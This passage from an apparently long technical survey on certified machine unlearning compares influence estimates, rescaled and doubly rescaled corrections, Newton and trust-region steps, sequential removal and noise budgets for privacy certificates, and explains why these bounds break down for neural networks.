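The removal effect and the Newton step's error match what Zou and colleagues measured in their simulations, so the extra √k in their proved bound probably does not describe typical removals. The gap has the same order as the removal effect, which fits the influence estimate's fixed shortfall in the proportional regime.

For worst-case removal, Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the Newton step's error has an additional term when d is large:

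k²d^(3/2)/n³

Removing samples that all lean towards the input of one retained sample moves the model along that input. This changes the retained sample's prediction, and hence its curvature, much more than a random removal would. On the scale of Zou and colleagues, the conjectured worst case at d = n is k/√n up to about k = √n and k²/n after that, which is below their proved bound for every k below n. At n = 1,000,000 and k = 100, the conjecture gives 0.1 and the proved bound gives 1, so proving the conjecture would allow about a tenfold reduction in noise.

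### Correcting each sample for its own curvature

The two parts of the influence estimate's shortfall, d/n and k/n, suggest separate corrections. The correction for d/n came first, in *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025). It uses a Newton step to estimate the effect of removing each sample on its own, then adds up these effects over the forget set.

For logistic regression this requires no new matrix inverse. The leverage of sample i is its share of the curvature along its own input:

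hᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) xᵢᵀH⁻¹xᵢ

For a single sample, the Newton step is the influence estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is the share of the curvature in the sample's own direction that the sample supplies. If that share is 20%, the estimate is multiplied by 1.25. The operator computes every hᵢ from the same H⁻¹ that the influence estimate uses, so the extra running time was negligible in the reported experiments. The rescaled estimate is still a sum over samples, so ranking the samples still finds the group with the largest predicted effect.

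Double rescaling, a correction for k/n added in 2026, multiplies the whole sum by n/(n − k). Removing k random samples removes about k/n of the curvature in every direction, and dividing by the remaining fraction, (n − k)/n, compensates for this. The next table shows the resulting relative errors. The rates for the two rescaled versions are upper bounds.

| | Random removal | Worst-case removal |
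|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | (k + d)/n | (k + d)/n |
| Rescaled | (k + √(kd))/n | (k + √(kd))/n |
| Doubly rescaled | √(kd)/n | (k + √(kd))/n |
| Newton step | √(kd)/n | (k + √(kd))/n |

With double rescaling, an additive estimate reaches the same order of accuracy as the Newton step for both random and worst-case removals, as long as k and d are far below √n. A single rescaling is enough for random sets when k is at most about d.

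In the mean example without a penalty, the rescaled estimate of the change is g/(n − 1) and the true change is g/(n − k). Multiplying the estimate by n/(n − k) makes it 0.1% larger than the true change for n = 1,000, whatever k is.

However, the repair factor n/(n − k) is too large if the penalty keeps its full size after the removal, because the remaining share of the curvature is then (N − k)/N, where N = n(1 + λ). The next table shows the effect of removing half of 1,000 samples.

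| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.022 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence estimate | 50% short | 49% short | 25% short |
| Rescaled | 50% short | 49% short | 25% short |
| Doubly rescaled | 0.1% too far | 2% too far | 50% too far |

The excess is still harmless at λ = 0.022, the largest value that Koh and colleagues chose by cross-validation. With a strong penalty, however, double rescaling is worse than no correction. The factor N/(N − k) would remove this problem in the mean example. If the penalty is part of each sample's loss, and so shrinks as samples are removed, n/(n − k) is correct for any λ.

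Neither factor helps much when a few samples share a direction that the other data barely cover. In the earlier example of a rare feature with λ = 0.0001, the influence estimate captures only 9% of the change when all ten samples with that feature are removed. Each of the ten has a leverage of 1/11, because the other nine supply most of the curvature along that feature, so rescaling raises the captured share only to 10%. The factor n/(n − k) adds almost nothing. If only one sample had the feature, the influence estimate would capture half of the change and the rescaled estimate would capture all of it.

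Rubinstein and Hopkins's 2025 theorem excludes such groups by assuming that different samples overlap little, as measured through H⁻¹. It also assumes that no single sample supplies nearly all the curvature in any direction. Under these conditions, the theorem bounds how much the rescaled estimate and the Newton step can differ in their effect on a smooth quantity f, such as a prediction.

They work out its size informally for least squares with normally distributed inputs and n larger than d by a constant factor. For k up to about n/√d, the difference is at most of order

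k²√d/n²

times the length of f's gradient. Since the Newton step is exact for least squares, this is the whole error. With n = 1,000,000, d = 100 and k = 10, it is 10⁻⁹. Giordano and colleagues' bound for the influence estimate is of order k²d⁴/n² in the same setting, or 0.01, and it applies only for k up to about n/d², or 100.

### Tests on real and simulated data

In their 2025 paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins repeated the tests of Koh and colleagues and added the rescaled estimate. The five data sets in their main comparison include photographs, emails and sound recordings. For most of them, they used a pretrained network to turn each sample into a list of features, then fitted logistic regressions with a mild penalty to those features. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the samples, choosing the forget sets and measuring the effects much as Koh and colleagues had.

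The influence estimate was usually too low. The rescaled estimate closely matched both the Newton step and retraining in nearly all cases, though it was visibly off on the sound recordings. It also stayed accurate in settings where the influence estimate did not. On IMDB film reviews with 512 features, the two estimates agreed for large training sets, but the influence estimate became worse as Rubinstein and Hopkins reduced the training set size n. On Dogfish, which has more features than samples, the influence estimate was accurate only with strong regularisation.

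The results also suggest why Koh and colleagues found high correlations between predicted and actual effects. If most samples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies all their influence estimates by about the same factor, so the unscaled estimates are too small but still in the right order. When leverage varies between groups, the order can also be wrong. On photographs of cats and dogs, the underestimates varied so much with how the forget set was chosen that a group with a larger predicted effect sometimes had a smaller actual effect.

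Rubinstein and Hopkins also tested the removal of poisoned data. They added one mislabelled photograph to the training set and estimated how removing it would change the prediction for that photograph. The influence estimate tended to be too small, and the rescaled estimate was much closer to the actual change. Someone using the influence estimate to find harmful samples could therefore miss the most unusual ones.

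The experiments in the 2026 paper cover only random removal. One uses simulated data with n = 65,536 and d = 512, and the other uses IMDB reviews with features from BERT, a pretrained language model. In both, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled estimate were substantially more accurate than the influence estimate and the rescaled estimate, especially for large k.

The rates may explain why this differs from the 2025 results, in which a single rescaling was usually enough. In the main comparison of 2025, the largest forget set was always smaller than d, with 80 samples against 512 features for the sound recordings, for example, and 480 against 2,048 for the cats and dogs. Most of the shortfall therefore comes from d/n, which a single rescaling corrects. In the simulated data of 2026, k = 4,096 would give the influence estimate a relative error of about 7%, ignoring constants. About 6 percentage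 points of this come from k/n, which only the factor n/(n − k) corrects. The corresponding rate for the Newton step is 2%.

Both 2026 experiments also fall outside the theorem's range. The theorem requires d to be far below √n, but d is twice √n in these experiments (512 against √65,536 = 256). The BERT features are not independent normal variables either. The methods still rank in the same order, which is some evidence for the conjecture that the rates hold for larger d.

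### Forget sets that differ from the rest of the data

Real removal requests are neither random nor chosen to do the most damage. One hospital may withdraw its patients' records, or many people may ask for the removal of the same kind of photograph. In *A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift*, Guo and Cao (2026) study such biased forget sets, whose removal leaves data with a different distribution from the original.

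They show that a second-order expansion's error in the retained gradient is at most proportional to ‖θ̂₋ₖ − θ̂‖², the square of the removal effect. This matches the rate of Rubinstein and Hopkins, who also prove a lower bound showing that the Newton step's error is that large in logistic regression. In their setting, a biased forget set affects the Newton step's error only through how far removing it moves the model.

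The same reasoning gives a rate between random and worst-case removal. Suppose the forget set comes from a group whose gradients at the original model have an average of length b. Their sum then has a systematic part of length kb and a random part of about √(kd), so the Newton step's error is of order

(k²b² + kd)/n²

The bias dominates once k exceeds d/b². With d = 100 and b = 0.5, the threshold is 400 samples. Smaller forget sets from the same group behave much like random ones.

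The worst-case bounds for the convex methods of Guo and colleagues and Sekhari and colleagues cover any forget set of up to k samples. A biased set does not invalidate the certificate because the operator has already added enough noise for it, though a random set of the same size then gets far more noise than it needs. Guo and Cao argue that most certified methods assume a random forget set and fail without one, which is too strong a claim for these convex methods.

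As a remedy, Guo and Cao propose replacing the single Newton step with several shorter ones. Each step minimises the quadratic approximation within a trust region, a ball in which the approximation should be reliable. They limit the ball's radius to ‖v‖/L, where v is the current gradient of the retained loss and L bounds how fast the gradient changes nearby. This is also the length of an ordinary gradient step of size 1/L. The error bound therefore shrinks by a constant factor per step, as in gradient descent, rather than quadratically, as with full Newton steps close to the minimum.

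They tested the method on small image classifiers, which the convex theory does not cover because they are neural networks. They removed images mostly from selected classes and measured the shift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. Removing up to 10,000 random images from CIFAR-10 gave values of at most 0.00002, while the biased forget sets in the table gave 0.104. They compared the method with a damped Newton step that Zhang and coauthors proposed in 2024.

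| Data | Accuracy gap to retraining, damped Newton step | Accuracy gap to retraining, trust region | Time, damped Newton step | Time, trust region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.2 points | 1.4 points | 14 s | 48 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.3 points | 3.2 points | 48 s | 158 s |
| SVHN | 11.2 points | 4.1 points | 105 s | 355 s |

The trust-region method cut the gap by about two thirds but took more than three times as long. Guo and Cao allowed it up to five steps on MNIST and ten on CIFAR-10, and did not compare it with the same number of ordinary Newton steps. The improvement may therefore come mostly from the extra steps rather than from the trust region.

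## Removing samples one after another, 2021 to 2026

The bounds so far assume that one batch of k samples is removed from an exactly trained model. In practice, requests arrive over months, and the operator may release a new model after each one. Removing k samples one at a time produces the same forget set as removing them in one batch, but the error can be very different, and an observer may have saved k released models instead of one.

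### How errors accumulate

At each request, the operator can return to the original model and estimate the effect of removing all the samples deleted so far. The model released after t removals then has the same error as if all t samples had been removed in one batch. The influence estimate works this way if the operator keeps using the original gradients and Hessian. The stored corrections of Qiao and colleagues also work this way, since both the estimate and the corrections are sums over samples.

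Alternatively, each update can start from the last approximate model. The steps are then shorter, which makes Newton's method more accurate, but the error from each update carries over to the next.

Guo and colleagues compute each update from the removed sample's gradient alone, so the small gradients left over from earlier updates add up. Recomputing the gradient over all retained samples accounts for these leftovers, so the next Newton step removes nearly all of the error from earlier updates.

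The table compares these methods on the earlier one-parameter logistic regression, in which removing 100 of the 200 samples with label 0 changes the parameter by 0.693.

| Method | Final error |
|---|---|
| One batch, one Newton step | 0.138 |
| One at a time, gradient of the removed sample only | 0.0023 |
| One at a time, gradient of all retained samples | 0.00004 |
| One batch, three Newton steps | 0.00002 |

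Removing samples one at a time is far more accurate than taking one Newton step on the batch, even when the errors left by each removal add up. Taking three Newton steps on the batch is slightly more accurate still and requires much less computation.

A short argument shows why inherited error stays small. Let e be the distance between the approximate and the exactly retrained model before a removal, and let s be the furthest that one removal can move the retrained model. The next update starts at most e + s from its target, so by the classical bound its error is at most

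(M/2μ)(e + s)²

Suppose e ≤ s ≤ μ/(2M). Then the new error is at most (2M/μ)s², which is no larger than s, so the same argument applies to the next removal. The error therefore never exceeds four times the bound for a single removal from an exact model, however many requests follow.

Neel and colleagues prove a similar result for gradient descent. If T steps shrink the distance by a factor γ^T, the error after each removal is at most γ^T(e + s), which never rises above

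s · γ^T/(1 − γ^T)

With κ = 10 and ten steps per request, this is 16% of s.

### What the operator keeps and what the certificate covers

In both arguments, the operator keeps a noise-free model and adds noise only to the copy it releases. The noise-free model has no certificate, so someone who breaks into the system could find traces of removed samples in it. Neel and colleagues call unlearning "perfect" if the operator keeps no such hidden model. Each update then has to start from the last released model, including its noise.

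They prove that gradient descent can recover from this noise with

ln(ln(4dt/δ)) / ln(1/γ)

extra steps at request t. For d = 1,000, δ = 0.0001 and κ = 10, that means 15 extra steps at the first request and 18 at the millionth.

A per-release certificate limits what an observer can learn from any one model, but an observer who has saved all k models can average out some of the noise. Protecting against this requires a certificate for the whole sequence. If each model has an error of at most r and fresh, independent noise, the k errors together form a vector of length up to √k·r. The noise on every model must therefore be √k times larger than for a per-release certificate.

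Even a whole-sequence certificate only guarantees that the releases look like a sequence of noisy, exactly retrained models. As with exact retraining, an observer can still learn about a removed sample by comparing the models from before and after its removal. Neel and colleagues limit this leak by adding enough fresh noise to make the two models together differentially private, with both ε and δ doubled.

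The required guarantee may also vary between requests. In *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026), each request can remove a single record or all of an organisation's records, and has its own ε and δ, which the operator learns only when the request arrives.

### One, two, two and three Newton steps

Shang, Zou, Zhu and Maleki analysed all four combinations in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, published in November 2026. They assume the proportional regime with more samples than parameters, normally distributed inputs, a smooth convex loss, and a smooth, strongly convex penalty whose total size stays fixed. The operator removes one sample at a time, in an order that depends neither on the data nor on earlier releases. The total number removed, k, can be any fixed fraction of n below 1.

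The table gives the number of Newton steps that suffice per removal, with high probability over the data and the noise. The rates omit logarithmic factors. The last column gives the largest increase in expected test loss, relative to the exactly retrained model, at any point in the sequence.

| Hidden model | Certificate | Newton steps | Error before noise | Noise per parameter | Rise in test loss |
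|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Each release | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Kept | Whole sequence | 2 | 1/n | √k/n | √k/n^1.5 |
| Not kept | Each release | 2 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/n^1.5 |
| Not kept | Whole sequence | 3 | 1/n | √k/n | √k/n^1.5 |

In this regime, removing one sample moves the retrained model by a distance of order 1, and one Newton step leaves an error of 1/√n. The step also multiplies any error left from earlier removals by about 1/√n, so an error of 1/√n after one removal adds only about 1/n to the error after the next.

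One step is too few for a certificate that covers the whole sequence of removals. The noise per parameter would be √(k/n), which does not shrink as n grows if k is a fixed fraction of the data, and it would change predictions by an amount of order 1. A second step reduces the noise to (√k)/n.

Without a hidden model, the next update starts from the noisy parameters. With noise of √k/n per parameter, the noise vector has a length of order 1, so it moves the starting point about as far from the target as the removal does. A third step corrects for this shift.

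Test loss rises less in the third row than in the first, even though the third row's requirements are stricter, because the second Newton step makes the model more accurate. An operator who keeps a hidden model could also take that step.

For a single batch, the proofs in this regime required k to grow more slowly than n^(1/3), or 100 samples at n = 1,000,000. The sequential result would allow 250,000 removals, but it requires computing at least one new gradient and Hessian for each. It also doesn't cover the worst-case forget set, because the order of removal must be independent of the data.

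This certificate doesn't depend on the data being typical, unlike the earlier high-dimensional ones. After each Newton step, the operator checks the norm of the gradient of the loss on the retained data, which bounds the distance to the retrained model. If the gradient is still too large after the allowed number of steps, the operator switches to gradient descent until it is small enough. The certificate covers only the released models, so an observer who can also see how long an update took, or whether it needed gradient descent, may learn more.

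Shang and colleagues also prove that these settings sometimes require two, two and three steps, respectively. For each setting, they construct a model in which, with high probability, at least one removal in the sequence needs that many steps. Their example for the second row uses a squared loss with a penalty whose curvature varies, because a squared penalty would make every Newton step exact. In this example, at least a quarter of the removals leave an error of order 1/√n after one step, far above the limit of 1/n.

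This theorem assumes the error limits and noise levels in the table, so it does not rule out an operator using fewer steps with a looser limit and more noise. This applies particularly to the third setting, where one step might be enough for an error of 1/√n.

### Tests with 300 removals

The experiments used logistic regression without a hidden model, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Shang and colleagues computed the Newton steps with the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies the Hessian by a series of vectors instead of inverting it.

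In the first test, they removed 300 of n = 1,200 samples one at a time from a model with d = 300. With a whole-sequence certificate, gradient descent needed about 125 times as much arithmetic as the Newton method when it used a line search, and about 132 times as much with a fixed step. In ten runs with 3,000 removals in total, 14 removals needed the fallback. The inputs varied 1,000 times more in one direction than in any other, which slows gradient descent greatly, so the Newton method's advantage would be smaller on data that varies more evenly across directions.

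A second test, with equal variance in all directions, shows how much noise the updates have to correct. Just before the 300th update, the model was on average 2.8 away from its target, mostly because of noise from the previous release. One Newton step reduced this distance to 0.12, and it was down to 0.00002 before new noise was added. By their formula, the noise vector is about 2.6 long, or 15% of the length of the true parameters, while a per-release certificate would need noise of length only 0.16.

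To measure the effect on test loss, they increased n from 600 to 4,800 and removed a quarter of the samples each time. The average increase in loss shrank as n^−1.44 for per-release certificates and n^−0.93 for whole sequences, close to the theoretical exponents of −1.5 and −1. Exactly retrained models with the same noise had almost the same loss, which suggests that the noise caused most of the increase and the Newton approximation very little.

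### Requests that depend on earlier releases

People may ask for removal because of what a released model reveals. In *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) give the example of security researchers who publish an attack that identifies certain people in the training data, and those people then ask for their data to be removed. Such requests depend on the released model, and therefore on any random choices made in training.

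Sharded retraining is exact when removal requests are fixed in advance, but it can fail when they are not. Suppose every sample appears twice in the data and the operator assigns the copies at random to three shards. Each shard's model classifies only its own samples correctly, so a majority vote is correct when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the samples. If someone requests the removal of all the samples that the vote gets right, each remaining pair is in a single shard and the vote is wrong on all of them. Full retraining would assign the remaining samples to new shards, and the vote would again be right on about two thirds of them.

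Gupta and colleagues carried out a similar attack on neural networks for three image data sets. They guessed which shard each sample belonged to by checking which model was most confident about it, then removed samples from half of the shards. The result differed measurably from retraining, but adding a modest amount of noise during training stopped the attack.

Gupta and colleagues also prove a general theorem that extends a guarantee, in slightly weaker form, from requests fixed in advance to requests that depend on earlier releases. It requires everything the operator publishes to be differentially private with respect to the random choices in training. Once published predictions have used up the privacy budget, the operator has to retrain in full. With a total budget of ε = 0.5, ε = 0.01 per prediction and δ = 10⁻⁶, this happens after 22 predictions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that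 the theorem's constants make it useless in most realistic settings.

Convex methods that draw their noise after the request don't need this remedy, because earlier releases can't contain information about noise that hasn't been drawn yet. Gupta and colleagues include the method of Guo and colleagues in this group, but that seems to be a mistake, since Guo and colleagues draw their noise vector before training.

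Even a guarantee that covers such requests may not protect removed records. *Forget Unlearning* (2022) constructs a method that satisfies a stricter version of Gupta and colleagues' definition and still reveals them. Other people's requests can cause this. Suppose a first model reveals a patient's diagnosis, and twenty other people ask for removal only if it is positive. After the patient's own record is removed, even an exactly retrained model may show whether those twenty are missing, and so reveal the diagnosis. *Forget Unlearning* therefore requires differential privacy with respect to the records themselves. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* excludes such cases by assuming that the other requests would have been the same if the removed group had never been in the data.

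### Noise that builds on earlier noise

If every release gets fresh noise, the noise needed to certify the whole sequence grows as √k. Kuang and Xia (October 2026) show that reusing the old noise can avoid this growth. They estimate every release with one Newton step from the original model. They then look for the minimax noise, which minimizes the worst-case value of the largest variance over all releases, while keeping the certificate for the whole sequence fixed at a given μ.

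Suppose that the error bound after t removals is at², for some constant a. With fresh noise, the certificate limits the sum of the squared ratios of error to noise. The best choice is the same variance for every release:

a²(1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + k⁴)/μ² ≈ (k/5) · (ak²)²/μ²

A single release after k removals requires noise with variance (ak²)²/μ². Certifying the whole sequence of releases multiplies this variance by about k/5, and the standard deviation by about √(k/5).

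Kuang and Xia's alternative is a random walk, in which the operator keeps the noise from the last release and adds a small new amount. An observer who already has the last release learns only from the change in the error, which is about 2at, rather than from the full error, at². The smallest possible total variance is the square of the sum of these changes, divided by μ². The changes add up to ak², so the last release needs only as much noise as a single batch would. Because the releases share most of their noise, averaging them no longer helps an observer much.

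Among Gaussian noise schemes fixed in advance, fresh noise is optimal if the operator can bound only the errors, and the random walk is optimal if the operator can bound only the changes. If the operator can bound both, the random walk is nearly optimal among these schemes for large n. An operator can do better by adapting the noise to the gradients and Hessians of the removed samples, which on some data reduces the variance by a factor of order (ln k)².

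The bounds hold for every forget set up to a chosen size limit, so the certificate also covers requests that depend on earlier releases. When a request would exceed the limit, the operator retrains exactly. Assuming d stays fixed as n grows, the theory guarantees that the error vanishes for the random walk if k grows as any power of n below 1, and for fresh noise if the power is below 4/5. In simulations with four parameters and a limit of 0.05·n^0.9 removals, the error rose overall with n for fresh noise and fell for the random walk.

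Both schemes require the operator to keep the original model, which still contains the effect of every removed sample.

### A noise budget for 400 requests

The earlier example with n = 1,000,000, d = 1,000 and λ = 0.1 shows how much these choices matter. The parameter vector has norm 1, and the error of one Newton step from an exact model is at most 500(k/n)². Suppose 400 requests arrive over a year and the operator wants one certificate with ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001 to cover all the releases together.

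| How the operator serves the requests | Models released | Length of noise vector |
|---|---|---|
| One batch at the end | 1 | 0.011 |
| Ten batches of 40 | 10 | 0.017 |
| One at a time, fresh noise | 400 | 0.098 |
| One at a time, random-walk noise | 400 | 0.011 at the end |
| One at a time, fresh noise, exact retraining at every hundredth request | 400 | 0.006 |
| One at a time, each update from the last hidden model | 400 | 0.0000014 |

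The first four methods start every estimate from the original model. Handling requests one at a time, with fresh noise for each, makes the total noise nine times as large as handling them in one batch. Batches of 40 avoid most of this increase, but people wait longer for their data to be removed. The random-walk figure assumes that Kuang and Xia's large-n result holds.

Retraining at every hundredth request resets the error to zero, and releasing an exactly retrained model uses none of the budget. However, after each retraining except the last, the operator has to compute a new Hessian, which takes as much work as 1,000 gradient steps.

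Starting each update from the last hidden model makes the noise negligible, because every Newton step corrects for only one removal. With conjugate gradients, each request takes about 20 passes over the retained data. Gradient descent from the same starting point would need about 50 for the same accuracy.

If the operator may keep only the last released model, each update also has to correct the previous noise, which increases the error and so requires more noise. For 400 requests, this raises the length of the noise vector only to about 0.000002. Beyond about 1,300 requests, no noise level satisfies the worst-case bound with a single Newton step, so the operator needs a second step for each request.

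## Neural networks, where the assumptions fail

Most of the bounds so far assume that the loss has a single minimum and that training reaches it. A neural network's loss usually has many minima, and training often stops before reaching any of them. The influence estimate can then be badly wrong even when only one sample is removed, so a small forget set no longer guarantees a small relative error.

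### What goes wrong

Even a linear model with two parameters can have many minima. Suppose it predicts x·θ, and gradient descent minimises the squared error without a penalty, starting from θ = (0, 0). One sample has input (1, 1) and target 2, and another has input (1, −1) and target 2. Training on both gives θ̂ = (2, 0), which fits them exactly. Without the second sample, every θ with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2 is a minimum.

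Gradient descent on a squared loss ends at the minimum closest to its starting point. Retraining from zero therefore gives (1, 1), which predicts 0 for the removed sample. Retraining from θ̂ leaves the parameters at (2, 0), which still predicts that sample's target exactly.

The influence estimate also stays at (2, 0). The removed sample has zero error, so its gradient and the resulting step are both zero. Damping, which adds a constant to the Hessian before inverting it, makes no difference. Adding a small penalty to the training objective does help, because the retrained model is then unique and the Newton step reaches it exactly, although the influence estimate still barely moves. Large networks that fit their training data almost perfectly can have the same problem, because their samples' gradients are almost zero.

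Early stopping causes a different error, because both formulas assume a gradient of zero at θ̂. If training stopped before the gradient reached zero, more training would move the model even with nothing removed, so a comparison with a longer retraining run mixes this movement with the effect of the removal.

A network's loss can also have zero or negative curvature in some directions. Where the curvature is negative, the Newton step moves toward the maximum of the local quadratic approximation, which has no minimum in that direction. Damping fixes this only if it exceeds the size of the most negative curvature, and if it does so only narrowly, the step becomes very large. With curvature −0.0009 and damping 0.001, the gradient is divided by 0.0001, which multiplies it by 10,000.

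Finally, retraining has no single result. Different random seeds change the starting parameters and the order of samples, so runs can end with very different parameters. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (Wu, Kambimbi and colleagues, 2026) shows that closeness in parameters limits the difference in any measure of behaviour that changes smoothly with them. But accuracy can jump when a parameter changes slightly, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions, for instance if two hidden units swap places along with all their connections.

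### Two studies of single removals, 2021 and 2022

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared influence estimates with retraining on networks of increasing size. They started with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements, for which they could compute the exact Hessian. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing single samples was 0.97 when they trained with weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) and 0.51 when they trained without it. Widening the hidden layers from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

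They retrained these networks from the original parameters, which favours the estimate because it avoids jumps to a distant minimum. Even so, for a 2,600-parameter network trained on handwritten digits with weight decay, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92, depending on the test image. This range covers only the training images with the largest predicted effects, and the correlations were much lower for the others.

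*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae et al., 2022) splits the difference between the influence estimate and a network retrained from scratch into five parts.

| Part | Cause |
|---|---|
| Warm-start gap | Retraining from the original model can reach a different minimum than retraining from scratch |
| Proximity gap | Damping holds the estimate near the original model |
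| Non-convergence gap | Retraining continues the unfinished training, but the estimate does not |
| Linearisation error | The estimate replaces the network and its loss with local approximations |
| Solver error | An iterative method only approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and the gradient |

The classical bounds for the influence estimate cover only linearisation error. Bae and colleagues found that, on tasks from image classification to language modelling, the first three parts of the table made up most of the distance between the estimate and the retrained model.

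They then identified a target that the influence estimate does approximate, the proximal Bregman response function. Extended from one removed sample to k, it is the θ that minimises

(1/n) · [D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] − (1/n) · (loss on the forget set) + (τ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

where τ is the damping strength. Dᵢ(θ) measures how far the prediction for sample i has moved from the original model's prediction. For squared error, it is half the squared difference between the two. For other losses, it is the loss at the new prediction minus the value there of the loss's tangent at the old one. The target therefore raises the loss on the forget set while keeping the predictions and parameters close to their original values. Every Dᵢ has a gradient of zero at θ̂, so this target treats the original model as fully trained, even if training stopped early.

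The next table shows the correlation between the influence estimate's predicted change in test loss and the actual change for three targets. In each case, Bae and colleagues removed one random image at a time from a tenth of MNIST.

| Network | Retrained from scratch | Retrained from the original model | Proximal Bregman response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
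| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate a model that keeps the original model's predictions on all the training data, including predictions that depend on the removed samples. This is useful for finding mislabelled samples, but not for unlearning, where the target is the usual one, a model that never saw the forget set.

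In experiments with a multilayer perceptron, removing more samples sharply increased the linearisation error and also widened the warm-start gap, because the loss surface changed more. Stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. Stronger damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so an operator who tunes damping to stabilise the computation may move the estimate further from the result of retraining.

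Linearisation error fell as the network became wider, whereas Basu, Pope and Feizi found worse estimates for wider networks. These results are compatible because linearisation error is a small part of the total error. The results for depth do conflict, since depth had no strong effect in the later study.

For convex models, the relative error shrinks as k/n goes to zero. The near-zero correlations for single removals suggest that a network's warm-start and non-convergence gaps don't have to shrink with k/n. A bound proportional to k² therefore cannot describe a network's whole error unless training and retraining reach the same minimum.

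### What the bounds for networks measure

A common way to extend the theory is to add enough curvature to make the loss convex, at least near the original model. The resulting theorems often bound the unlearned model's distance from something other than the retrained network.

Guo and Cao assume that the retained loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² has positive curvature wherever their trust-region steps go, and they bound the distance to the minimiser of this penalised loss. That minimiser can be the right target if the original training used the same penalty. Otherwise the penalty shifts the minimiser towards zero, and more steps bring the estimate closer to the shifted minimiser rather than to the retrained network.

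The curvature assumption also covers only the region that the steps pass through, while retraining from a random start may end in another region. Noise based on this bound can therefore be large enough to hide the distance to a nearby minimum but too small to certify removal relative to retraining from scratch.

Hu, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Editable Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove a bound for a network that first predicts concepts a person can read, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts a label from them. Their theorem covers the influence estimate for the concept predictor. Let μ and ν be the lowest curvatures of the retained and the full loss at the original model, both including the penalty, and let G bound the gradients. The error is at most a constant times k²/μ³, plus

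kG · (1/μ + 1/ν)

Hu and colleagues describe the bound as linear in k, although it also contains the k² term. The linear part seems to come from a sign error in the proof. The Newton step is A⁻¹g and the influence step is H⁻¹g, so they differ by (A⁻¹ − H⁻¹)g, but the proof bounds (A⁻¹ + H⁻¹)g. With the minus sign, the difference is H⁻¹CA⁻¹g, which grows as k² in the worst case, as in the classical theory.

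As stated, the theorem's linear term is larger than kG/μ, the bound on the length of the Newton step, so the theorem cannot show that the edited model is closer to the retrained model than the original is. The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex in the parameters, but the concept predictor in the experiments is a ResNet-18, whose loss is not convex.

The experiments are more encouraging than the theorem. Hu and colleagues removed a random 3% of the samples from three data sets and compared F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. On knee X-rays, the edited model scored 0.880 and the retrained one 0.881, and editing took 2.5 minutes, compared with 319 for retraining. On bird photographs, the edited model's score stayed about 0.0025 below the retrained model's when they removed between 1% and 10% of the data. But F1 is an insensitive measure of error here, because removing a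 few percent of the data at random usually changes a classifier's score very little.

They also removed 200 bird photographs and measured how strongly the model appeared to recognise them. The average score fell from 0.0635 to 0.0521. Photographs outside the training data scored 0.0495, so the edit closed about 81% of the gap.

Bui, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *On Newton's Method to Unlearn Neural Networks*, let the size of the removal set the damping. They add a cubic term to the parabola behind the Newton step, following Nesterov and Polyak's work of 2006. If the retained Hessian changes by at most 2L per unit of distance, the step Δ minimises

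−g·Δ + ½ΔᵀAΔ + (L/3)‖Δ‖³

where A is again the retained Hessian at the original model. Setting the gradient to zero gives

Δ = (A + L‖Δ‖I)⁻¹g

This is a damped Newton step with damping L‖Δ‖, so a longer step gets more damping. If the curvature is zero in every direction, the step has length √(‖g‖/L), whereas an ordinary Newton step would be infinite.

For strongly convex losses, fixed damping leaves a gradient of order k, but this choice leaves only L‖Δ‖², which is of order k², like the error from the changing Hessian. For networks, it guarantees only that the step cannot increase the retained loss, because the cubic expression never underestimates the change in that loss. This doesn't bound the distance to the retrained network.

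*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* fine-tunes on the retained data with added noise instead of estimating the retrained network. Its guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the loss. A simplified version of the argument first shrinks any parameter vector longer than c to length c. The original and retrained models are then at most 2c apart for any forget set, and enough noise makes them hard to tell apart. Fine-tuning both models on the retained data afterwards cannot reveal the forget set.

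The noise in this version doesn't depend on k, but it is large. For ε = 1, δ = 0.0001 and 11 million parameters, about the size of a ResNet-18, adding all the noise at once requires a vector whose length is about 29,000 times c. The published method spreads the noise over many fine-tuning steps.

### Recent comparisons with retraining

Inverting the Hessian of a large network takes too much computation, so practical methods approximate the inverse or leave it out. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, leave it out. They look for an artificial sample whose addition would cancel the effect of a removed one. It needs the opposite gradient, so learning it amounts to raising the loss on the removed sample. To protect the other predictions, they lower the loss on the retained data in the same step:

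θ̂ − η · (sum of retained gradients − sum of forget-set gradients)

At a minimum, the two sums are equal and opposite, so the update is θ̂ + 2ηg. Apart from the step size, this matches the influence estimate only if the loss has the same curvature in every direction in which g has a component. If the curvatures in two directions are 1 and 100, a step size that is right for the more curved direction covers only 1% of the required distance in the other. Liu and colleagues also add a penalty on the length of each sample's gradient during the original training, to limit the damage from outliers.

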